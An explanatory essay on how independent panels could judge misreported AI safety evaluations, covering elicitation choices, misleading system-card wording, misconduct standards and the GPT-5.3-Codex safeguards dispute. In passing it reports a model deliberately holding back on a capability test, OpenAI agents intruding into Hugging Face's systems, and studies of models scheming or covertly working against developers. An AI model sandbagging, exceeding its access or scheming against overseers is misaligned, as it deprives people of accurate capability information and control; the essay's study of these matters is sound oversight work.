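# Voluntary expert panels for judging misreported AI safety evaluations

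## What would an expert panel on misreported AI safety tests do?

An expert panel of outside specialists would hear allegations that an AI company misled readers about a safety test, examine the evidence and publish its findings. The relevant companies are the developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It then describes its tests, results and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. Misreporting means publishing or withholding information about an evaluation in a way that gives readers a false idea of what it showed, whether or not anyone intended this. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have set up a standing body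 to rule on such allegations.

### How a test result reaches the public

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a well-defended company network with little human help. It starts from its safety framework, a published policy setting out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The level of capability at which it must add safeguards is the capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes a usual procedure with two stages, in which the developer assesses whether the model crosses a threshold and, if it does, applies safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The capability assessment matters a great deal because the developer doesn't go on to assess safeguards for a model that stays below the threshold.

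Thresholds are usually stated in words ("able to attack a defended network"), so somebody has to translate them into scores. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models itself, describes how it does this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of work. AISI aimed to map the ways a model could contribute to harm, build tests for each, and define in advance which results would count as above the threshold. In the imagined case, the developer picks twenty hacking exercises and decides that a model which solves ten or more has crossed the threshold. An outsider can read the framework, but unless the developer also published the passing score beforehand, the outsider has to trust that the developer settled on ten before it saw the result.

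The exercises are a common type called "capture the flag", in which the model must use software tools to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. They substitute for a direct test of large-scale harm, which would itself be dangerous, but they can mislead. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a reviewer might ask whether such exercises test offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. An outsider must trust the developer's choice of exercises, and must also trust that the developer did not run other exercises and leave out the results.

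The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out all that a model can do. AISI lists several methods, including rewording the instructions, adjusting the model's settings, giving it extra training on similar tasks, circumventing the safeguards that make it refuse, and building software around it that supplies tools or queries it repeatedly. The amount of elicitation the developer does can decide the outcome. If the model solves each of the twenty exercises in 30 per cent of attempts, it will solve about 6 with a single attempt at each. If the developer allows five independent attempts at each exercise and counts any success, the chance of solving a given exercise rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The expected score then rises to nearly 17, which is above the threshold of ten.

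Neither number is right for every case, because a real attacker can often try again, but a failed attempt may also set off an alarm. AISI considers it an open scientific question how fully any evaluation can draw out a model's capabilities, and it did not claim to have come close to the ceiling itself. A developer that tunes its methods on the same exercises it later uses for the test will instead overestimate the model, so evaluators keep the two sets separate. An outsider has to trust that the developer described its effort accurately and has no record of a stronger run.

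Even in this example, where the model either finds the hidden text or does not, somebody must decide how to score runs that crashed and runs in which the model declined to hack. Counting a refusal as a failure makes a capable model look weak. Open-ended questions, such as requests for help with a laboratory procedure, need more judgement. AISI has another language model grade these answers against a marking scheme written by subject experts, and checks that grader against scores from human experts. Readers of a system card typically get only the total and cannot go through the individual answers.

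The developer then compares the score with the threshold, and often with a baseline, which is the score of human experts, novices or an earlier model on the same tasks. Readers also have to trust that the model tested was the model released, or close enough to it. Finally, somebody reports the result in a sentence whose numbers may all be correct: "The model solved 6 of 20 exercises and does not reach our threshold for cyber capability."

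System cards vary in how much they add to such a sentence. Details of how the developer reached its results "can be scant", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what such reports include or leave out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely establish from public information the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. The last is the hardest for an outsider to check, since an omission leaves no trace in the published text.

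### Evaluator, auditor, regulator, adjudicator

Several kinds of outsiders might be interested in the hypothetical sentence about 6 exercises out of 20, and public discussion tends not to distinguish between these groups.

An evaluator tests the model. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, already do this regularly, though on the developer's terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before release but received four, NPR reported. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, are newer. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had taken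 on Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the team and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but judges that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

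The more important limit here is the kind of work the four firms will do. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether selected OpenAI models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A team doing that work may well come across a misreported result, but hearing from people who allege misreporting is not part of any of the four firms' announced work.

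An auditor checks a developer's practices routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to have deep access to confidential information so that they can verify developers' safety claims. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and California has created an official designation for verification organisations but does not require developers to use one. An audit might catch the five-attempt result if the auditor happened to sample that evaluation.

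Regulators, public prosecutors and attorneys general enforce the law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents, ITPro reported. In the same month, the Australian government announced that it would legislate for a new regulator of the most capable AI, with significant penalties, although Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says that no draft legislation exists yet. These authorities have powers that no private body has, but they judge whether a company broke the law, and a system card can mislead readers even when no one has established that the company did so illegally.

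The adjudicator decides a disputed allegation about a particular published claim. It starts work when somebody complains, hears both the complainant and the developer, and gives an answer with reasons. Much of the technique already exists under other names. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word "confirmation" for outside work that re-runs a developer's tests, examines whether they measure what they should, or checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. An adjudicator would need to be able to do all three, or to hire people who can. It could not be the organisation that produced the disputed result, though an evaluator whose own test produced that result could give evidence about it.

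### Non-statutory and unpaid

The panel is non-statutory, and its members may be unpaid. These are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse because "voluntary" can describe both.

A non-statutory panel is one that no legislature created. Its authority comes from developers' promises to cooperate, from contracts, or from its members' reputations. An unpaid panel's members receive no fee for their time. A panel can have either of these features without the other. For example, a legislature could create a panel with power to demand documents and fill it with volunteers who claim only their travel costs, while a panel with no legal standing could pay its members well. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something close to the second arrangement for disputes over the findings of verification organisations: a skilled panel that took no part in the original evaluation, paid from a reserve fund.

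Whether a panel has legal backing determines what happens when a developer refuses to hand over its records. Whether it pays its members determines who can afford to serve, for how long, and to whom they might feel indebted. Even if members are unpaid, somebody has to pay for secure computers, legal advice, and rerunning the tests on a large model. Calling a panel "voluntary" settles neither question, so a proposal should state whether the panel would have legal backing and whether its members would be paid.

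### An imagined case

A former employee of the developer writes to the panel. She alleges that the system card reported the single-attempt score of 6 out of 20 although colleagues had also run the five-attempt version, which gave 17, and that the developer had promised in its safety framework to test what a persistent attacker could achieve. The panel's secretary checks that the complaint concerns a published claim and is specific enough to investigate, then picks three members with no ties to the developer, its rivals or the complainant. The panel sends the developer the allegation, withholding the complainant's name if she has asked, and requests that it reply in writing and preserve all records. The developer agrees to cooperate under a confidentiality agreement. It replies that the five-attempt score did not belong in the system card because that run used an early version of the model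 and a faulty exercise set. The members inspect the logs of every run, compare the versions of the model and the exercises, read earlier drafts of the system card, interview the staff who wrote it, and ask a third-party evaluator to repeat both versions of the test on the released model. The model scores 5 with one attempt and 15 with five. Both sides receive a draft and may correct errors of fact, but neither may veto the conclusion. The panel then publishes its finding that the reported score was accurate and the exercises were sound, but that omitting the five-attempt score misled readers about whether the model had crossed the threshold. It adds that the evidence does not show that anyone intended this, and lists the records it did not see. If the developer had refused to take part, the panel could have published the refusal and referred the matter to a regulator or another authority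 able to act on it.

### Existing bodies and proposals

Kalkar and colleagues describe the institutions around independent evaluation, including adjudication bodies, as "nascent". Several organisations and plans involve similar work, but none involves judging misreported AI safety tests.

The most prominent is an industry plan for a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model is the American organisation through which the securities industry oversees its own brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government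 oversight. Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that it would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what voluntary commitments mean in practice and set qualifications for auditors. These tasks do not include ruling on accusations against members. That role could be added later, but the body would then be judging companies that founded it.

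According to Tech Policy Press, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts whose mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement. The panel also comments on particular events. Its first thematic brief dealt with the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated the episode as a failure of the model more than of the company. An assessment of this kind differs from a ruling, which requires a complainant, a reply and a disputed statement.

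Two proposals come closer. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) contains a term sheet for an independent foundation that would collect developers' answers to three questions about control of their systems, judge each answer against published requirements, give reasons, and issue emergency statements after incidents. The foundation would judge the answers developers give in public and would not inspect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. That would not have been enough in the case of the missing five-attempt run, which depended on internal logs. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) goes further on evidence by proposing that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, appoint a confidential panel of five to seven members. The panel would see restricted material behind a safety claim and publish a statement of 200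 to 500 words on whether it is adequate. But it would review only papers submitted to the conference, so it would not cover a system card that a company posts on its own website.

### Why people want one

The main argument for a panel is that developers have a conflict of interest, because they gain from the results they report. In the imagined example, the company can release its model without further safeguards if it reports a score of 6, but faces expense and delay if it reports 17, and its own employees choose which score to report. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) that companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. In Kahn's summary, consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what the companies say about their tests.

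Outside testers reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial", as NPR reported. An evaluator that hopes for access to a company's next model has a reason to hesitate before accusing that company. Government testers face different pressures. Staff at the American centre for AI testing, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

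None of this proves that developers misreport. A company with a motive to shade its results may still report them honestly, and poor evidence often has innocent causes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes important gaps that outside reviewers found in a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model was incapable of scheming against its overseers. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field and did not single out the company. Telling such a gap from a misleading report takes access, expertise and time that most readers of a system card do not have. The panel would also help honest developers. A company that is falsely accused can currently do little more than deny the accusation, and its denial comes from the same interested party as the original report.

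## When is a safety evaluation misreported, and not just mistaken?

A developer that publishes only the reassuring results has misreported its evaluation, even if the testing was thorough and the model later proves harmless. Testing a model badly but describing the test accurately is a mistake, which a competent reader can spot. A panel has to distinguish between the two because the science of testing AI models is immature and a determined critic can find fault with most evaluations.

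### One test and four scores

Suppose a developer gives its new model 200 biology tasks, such as finding the error in a laboratory protocol. With its safeguards on, the model refuses most of them and solves 10. With the safeguards off, it solves 70. The developer then gives it a search engine and design software, allows it up to ten attempts at each task, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model now solves 110. Expert biologists, with one attempt and no special software, solve 80. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that matches experts on this test.

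All four scores are accurate. Whether a report of them is accurate depends on the sentence.

| Published sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "With its safeguards on, the model solved 10 of 200 tasks." | True, but misleading on its own | A reader may take 10 as the limit of what the model can do. |
| "The model can solve only 10 of the 200 tasks." | False | It solved 70 once the developer switched the safeguards off. |
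| "Without safeguards, the model solved 70 tasks, fewer than the experts' 80." | Misleading | Both numbers are right, but the reader does not learn about the 110. |
| "The model did not match the experts in any of our tests." | False | With tools and repeated attempts it solved 30 more tasks than they did. |
| "With tools and up to ten attempts per task, the model solved 110. Experts solved 80 with one attempt and no tools." | True | The reader can see that the conditions were uneven. |
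| "The model outperforms expert biologists." | Misleading | The experts worked under harder conditions, and 200 tasks are a small part of a biologist's work. |

The last sentence overstates the danger, which a company might do to impress investors or customers. A panel would have to treat that as misreporting too.

The sentence about 70 would probably cause the most argument. The developer could reply that counting the best of ten attempts assumes the user can recognise the right answer. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a biology protocol might need weeks in a laboratory to find out which of ten answers was correct. That may be a good reason to give the 110 less weight, but the developer can make that argument in the system card, next to the number. A workable test is to treat an omission as misleading if a competent reader who learned the missing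 fact would have reason to reconsider the conclusion. Here the missing fact is a score on the other side of the threshold, so the reader clearly would.

Even the comparison of 70 with 80 is weaker than it looks. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the experts' lead of 5 percentage points has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/200 + 0.40 × 0.60/200), or about 4.8 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 4 points behind the model to 14 points ahead. (A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, since both sides attempted the same tasks.) A developer that wrote "below expert level" on this evidence would be claiming more than it had measured. The 15-point gap between 110 and 80 is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, though it may well be due to the uneven conditions.

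### From altered numbers to unsupported conclusions

Invented or altered results are the easiest misreporting to prove if the panel can see the developer's records. If the system card gives a score of 70 and the log shows 90, or no log exists, the panel can establish the main fact without judging the science, though it would still need to rule out a copying error. As a warning to AI developers, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recall in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years. They do not accuse any AI developer of doing the same.

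Omitted results are harder to judge, because the panel must establish that the run took place, that it tested the same thing, and that it would have mattered to a reader. Developers do many trial runs while they debug a test, and readers wouldn't want to see them all. But the choice of which runs to report can change the score a great deal. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts, got about 0.72, and published the change. If it had known the higher score from the start and withheld it, the same two scores would be evidence of misreporting.

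To judge whether a developer has presented a safeguarded score as raw capability, the panel has to consider both the test settings and how readers would understand the wording. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what developers had published about the previous generation of models. They found that companies rarely reported results both before and after adding safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, and wrote that the model refused more often than its predecessors without giving a rate. Meta described its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that didn't make clear which version it had tested. In a separate set of cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but those models still refused requests.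 Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not define how often that version refused. OpenAI did best, reporting detailed results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues' own experiment suggests what a reader loses when a report gives only a model's capability or only its compliance with dangerous requests. Companies keep their unsafeguarded models private, so the researchers estimated capability from chemistry questions that the released models hardly ever refuse. They then asked the same models 39 dangerous questions to see how often they complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, answering 70 to 75 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would think the two equally risky, while one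 who saw only the compliance rates would group o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which complied about as rarely but answered only 45 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly. Thirty-nine questions are too few to settle anything about these models, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration.

Reporting only one of the two results can be defensible. If a model can't do anything dangerous with its safeguards off, the developer has made its case, and the refusal rate adds little. Bowen and colleagues answer that both results help people plan for later models. That is a reason for better reporting, but not for accusing a company that reports one result and labels it properly. In the 200-task example, the developer starts misreporting when it lets readers mistake the figure of 10 for the figure of 70.

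Weak elicitation is harder still, because the panel must compare the test the developer ran with one it could have run. In 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. Anthropic did warn that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with more effort and raised the score on one set from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta was wrong about what its test had shown, even though its conclusion that the model lacked dangerous capabilities turned out to be correct. Results like these prove that a test was weak, but to prove misreporting, a panel would also need to show that the developer had overstated its effort or left out details needed to judge it.

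Misreporting is hardest to prove when the dispute is over whether the results support the conclusion, because the two sides may agree on every fact. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions that her graduate-school journal club asked about every scientific paper: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? Reports from three developers in 2025 do not answer the second question well. OpenAI, for example, wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four knowledge and troubleshooting tests in the report. OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, meaning that models score too near the maximum for the test to tell them apart. It did not explain why it still judged o3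 to be below the threshold, or what result would have changed its mind.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no dangerous capabilities in this area and gave results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for biological weapons. It mentioned cut-off scores for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. The cybersecurity results had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. OpenAI judged that its models did not succeed often enough to be dangerous, but it did not say what success rate would be. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were at least low enough to make its conclusion plausible.

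These faults are serious, but anyone could find them by reading the published reports, and a company that wanted to deceive would be unlikely to print scores that undercut its own conclusion. A panel could fairly call the conclusions unexplained, but it would need to see the companies' unpublished reasoning before calling them unsupported.

Without access to records, the order of difficulty roughly reverses. A reader can see that a conclusion goes further than the reported results support, but has almost no way to discover that someone altered a number. Public criticism of system cards therefore tends to focus on weak reasoning, and we can infer very little about how often developers alter results from the lack of public evidence that they do.

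### What later system cards changed

By 2026 Anthropic had dealt with several of these complaints. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that all results come from the final version of the model with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Because the ordinary model tends to refuse biology tasks, Anthropic also ran the biological tests on a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. It then looked for signs that refusals or deliberate underperformance had lowered the scores. Another model graded 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the twenty that looked suspicious. One did show the model holding back, but none of the twenty came from the helpful-only version.

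Anthropic also now publishes dated lists of corrections. Six days after issuing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it changed the description of one test from a limit of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to an unlimited budget. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected several figures that named the wrong model and one statement about the setting at which a model had scored best. Small errors about test conditions evidently happen often, even at a company that corrects them. A panel can use such a list as evidence of what the company knew and when.

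People still dispute the conclusions of safety evaluations even when developers describe the evidence better. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, which saw an unredacted copy of the report, found the evidence "generally clearly represented". But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Even if Anthropic reported that survey accurately, the evidence for the finding would still be narrow. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has argued that assessments of whether models have harmful aims are less reliable than developers present them to be in system cards. These disputes are about judgement, and a panel would have to be careful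 not to turn a scientific disagreement into a charge of misreporting.

### A chart with the wrong label

The Claude Mythos Preview system card also contains what looks like an honest error. Anthropic asked several models about things that do not exist, such as made-up theories, first directly and then in a question that assumed they existed. It counted a model as dishonest if the model denied the thing existed when asked directly but accepted the assumption in the second question. The resulting chart is captioned "Dishonesty rate", and Claude Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80.0 per cent. But in the text below the chart, Anthropic describes the same model as the most consistent of those tested and the most likely to push back.

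The chart's caption contradicts the text. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside guide to the system card, presents the bars as honesty rates, 76.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5, which fits the text. A reader who raised the problem online noticed that a chart two pages later, on how often models make things up, seems to have the same reversal. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model, but its corrections do not mention either chart.

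The chart concerns honesty, not dangerous capabilities, but it is a good test of how a panel should reason. A person who looked only at the chart would form a false belief, so the chart is misreported under a definition that ignores intent. Almost everything else suggests an accident. The error makes Anthropic's new model look less honest than its predecessors, and the correct description is directly below the chart. A panel would ask for the counts behind the bars and ask when the company learned of the error, since an error that a company knowingly leaves in place for months is no longer quite honest. If the same error had made a model look less able to hack into computers, people would suspect a motive, but the panel should ask the same questions.

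### The American rule on research misconduct

Since 2000 the US government has had a common definition of misconduct in research it funds, which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record does not accurately represent the research. A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The allegation must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not to be true.

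The definition would rarely apply to a system card directly, because developers pay for their own tests. A panel could use it as a model, but it covers some kinds of misreporting better than others. An invented score is fabrication. Leaving out the 110, or presenting the 10 as the model's full ability, could be falsification, which includes omissions that distort the record. Weak elicitation would usually count as error, and a disagreement over whether 70 solved tasks make a model safe as a difference of opinion.

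The requirement of a departure from accepted practice is harder to apply. When a biologist is accused of deleting inconvenient measurements, colleagues can testify about the field's long-settled practices. AI developers have no settled practice for how many attempts to allow or which runs to report, so a company that left out its ten-attempt score could plausibly reply that its rivals do the same.

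### Should a panel have to prove intent?

People who would require proof of intent can point out that an accusation of misreporting may end someone's career, and that the public will hear "misled" as "lied" however carefully a panel words its finding. They can also argue that companies would be safer publishing less if every mistake could lead to an adverse finding. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages, and a company that publishes that much will make mistakes. Developers would also be slower to issue corrections, since each one would look like an admission of guilt.

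But a misleading system card misinforms its readers just as much when its author didn't intend to mislead them. Intent is also hard to locate in a company. The engineer who ran the tests may know about the 110, while the person who wrote the system card saw only the 70 and the executive who approved the release heard only that the model had passed. It's possible that none of them lied. A rule that required intent would even reward a company for keeping unfavorable results from its writers. And a panel without legal powers would struggle to prove intent, since that usually takes private messages and testimony under oath.

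Requiring intent can also lead a panel to dismiss a strong case. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that a developer left out an important result, and 60 per cent likely that the omission was deliberate if it happened. The chance of a deliberate omission is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. A panel that asked only whether deliberate omission was more likely than not would dismiss the complaint, and the public would never learn that a result was probably left out.

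A panel can avoid most of these difficulties by making two findings. The first would be whether the published account misled readers on a point that mattered, regardless of intent. The second would be whether the conduct was intentional, knowing or reckless, which are the research rule's categories. If the panel lacked the evidence to judge state of mind, it would say that it had no basis for a view. Recklessness would cover a company that knew its writers were not seeing the full results and did nothing about it. Laws against false statements may set their own tests of intent, but the panel would not be applying them. If a company corrected an error promptly, the panel could record that in its finding, which would reduce the incentive to keep quiet. Some of the public would still take the first finding alone as an accusation of lying, and clear wording could make that less common but not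 prevent it.

### The need for a written standard

The first finding depends on what a reader was entitled to know, and the panel should have a written standard for that before a complaint arrives. OpenAI and its critics have already disagreed over what OpenAI's safety framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. Without a written standard, panel members would rely on their own views of good practice, and a developer could fairly complain that nobody had told it the rules.

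STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and her co-authors wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, is the most detailed candidate. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests and awards a full point, half a point or nothing for each. In the 200-task example, the developer would have to identify the version of the model it tested, explain how it differed from the released one, and list the safeguards in place, the tools and number of attempts it allowed, and the number of runs behind each score, with a measure of uncertainty. It would also have to describe the experts, explain how their test differed from the model's, and state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, or its absence, and whether it chose those scores before or after seeing the results.

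The criterion on alternative test conditions would help a panel most. Developers must report the results of any major variation in a test, such as access to different tools, or state explicitly that they did not try one. A developer that had obtained the 110 could then report it, leave a visible gap, or falsely state that it had not tried that variation, which its own logs would contradict. A panel could prove such a false statement much more easily than an omission.

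The panel cannot use STREAM as its only rulebook. McCaslin and colleagues designed it to measure how fully a developer reports, and they warn that a report can meet the standard even if the underlying tests are badly flawed. A report full of invented numbers could also score well. A low score does not prove misreporting, because STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself. A company that described its human experts in a separate paper would lose points without having hidden anything. STREAM also lets companies withhold dangerous details if they state that they have given them to an independent body and that body confirms the relevant facts. The first version covers only chemical and biological question sets, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

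Developers have begun to publish their own advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". The advice mainly concerns tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it responds well to a user in crisis, but much of it also applies to tests of what a model can do. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists the advice's three priorities as deciding what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. Anthropic also recommends that developers document how they configured each test so that others can repeat it.

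A panel could reasonably ask Anthropic why one of its system cards fell short of this advice, but it couldn't hold a rival to a document the rival never accepted. The panel would need to adopt a standard in advance that covers more than biology, and judge each system card by the version of the standard in force when the developer published the card.

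## Who has judged accusations against AI developers so far?

In most cases, nobody outside the accused company has ruled on the accusation. Critics have made serious accusations against OpenAI, Google and Meta since 2025. Usually the company has denied them through a spokesperson, and the dispute has been left unresolved. Four of these disputes are worth examining because they raise different kinds of question. A dispute about facts concerns what a model did or what a company knew, and good records can settle it. In a dispute about meaning, the two sides may agree on every fact but disagree about what the company had promised. A dispute about timing concerns when the company had to act. Accusations tend to mix these kinds of question, and some concern broken commitments rather than misreported tests.

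### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety framework. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken a California law, SB 53, by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

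The two sides agree on much of what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal use. The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenAI needed those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists danger levels in a table, with one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model that could bypass its controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other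 risk. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some basis. Misalignment safeguards mainly address the danger of a model bypassing its controls, and OpenAI made that danger conditional on autonomy. A reader who assumes that each safeguard addresses the risk listed beside it could apply the same condition to the safeguards. Another table in the framework can support either side. It lists a misalignment report as the potential response when a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area. Read literally, this includes GPT-5.3-Codex, but the entry is in the row for long-range autonomy and may apply only to models that have it.

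Another passage supports the Midas Project. OpenAI lists several arguments that could show its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI has to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, not use it as a reason to skip the report.

Outside readers have mostly sided with the watchdog. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, said the rule "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, both called the passage unambiguous.

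Even if OpenAI is right about the meaning, it still needed grounds to believe that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a cyberattack. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests had shown no such ability and that its internal experts agreed. But it admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or cut-off scores for long-range autonomy.

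The evidence in the system card is mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, however, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, and OpenAI wrote that its behaviour suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours. The only proxy OpenAI named was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mowshowitz gives the model's score on the current version as 77.3 per cent, against 64 per cent for its predecessor, but there is no cut-off for judging whether that score is reassuring.

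Mowshowitz also points to an inconsistency. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, so he thinks it should have done the same for autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the model had crossed all three of its warning thresholds for cyber capability, while OpenAI had no comparable evidence about autonomy. That answer is weak, because OpenAI had said ten months earlier that it needed better ways to measure autonomy, and it still had no autonomy threshold that the model could have crossed.

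At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such questions. Senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. California's attorney general can enforce the law, but his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, the attorney general was still building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). As of late November 2026, no authority appears to have ruled publicly on the accusation.

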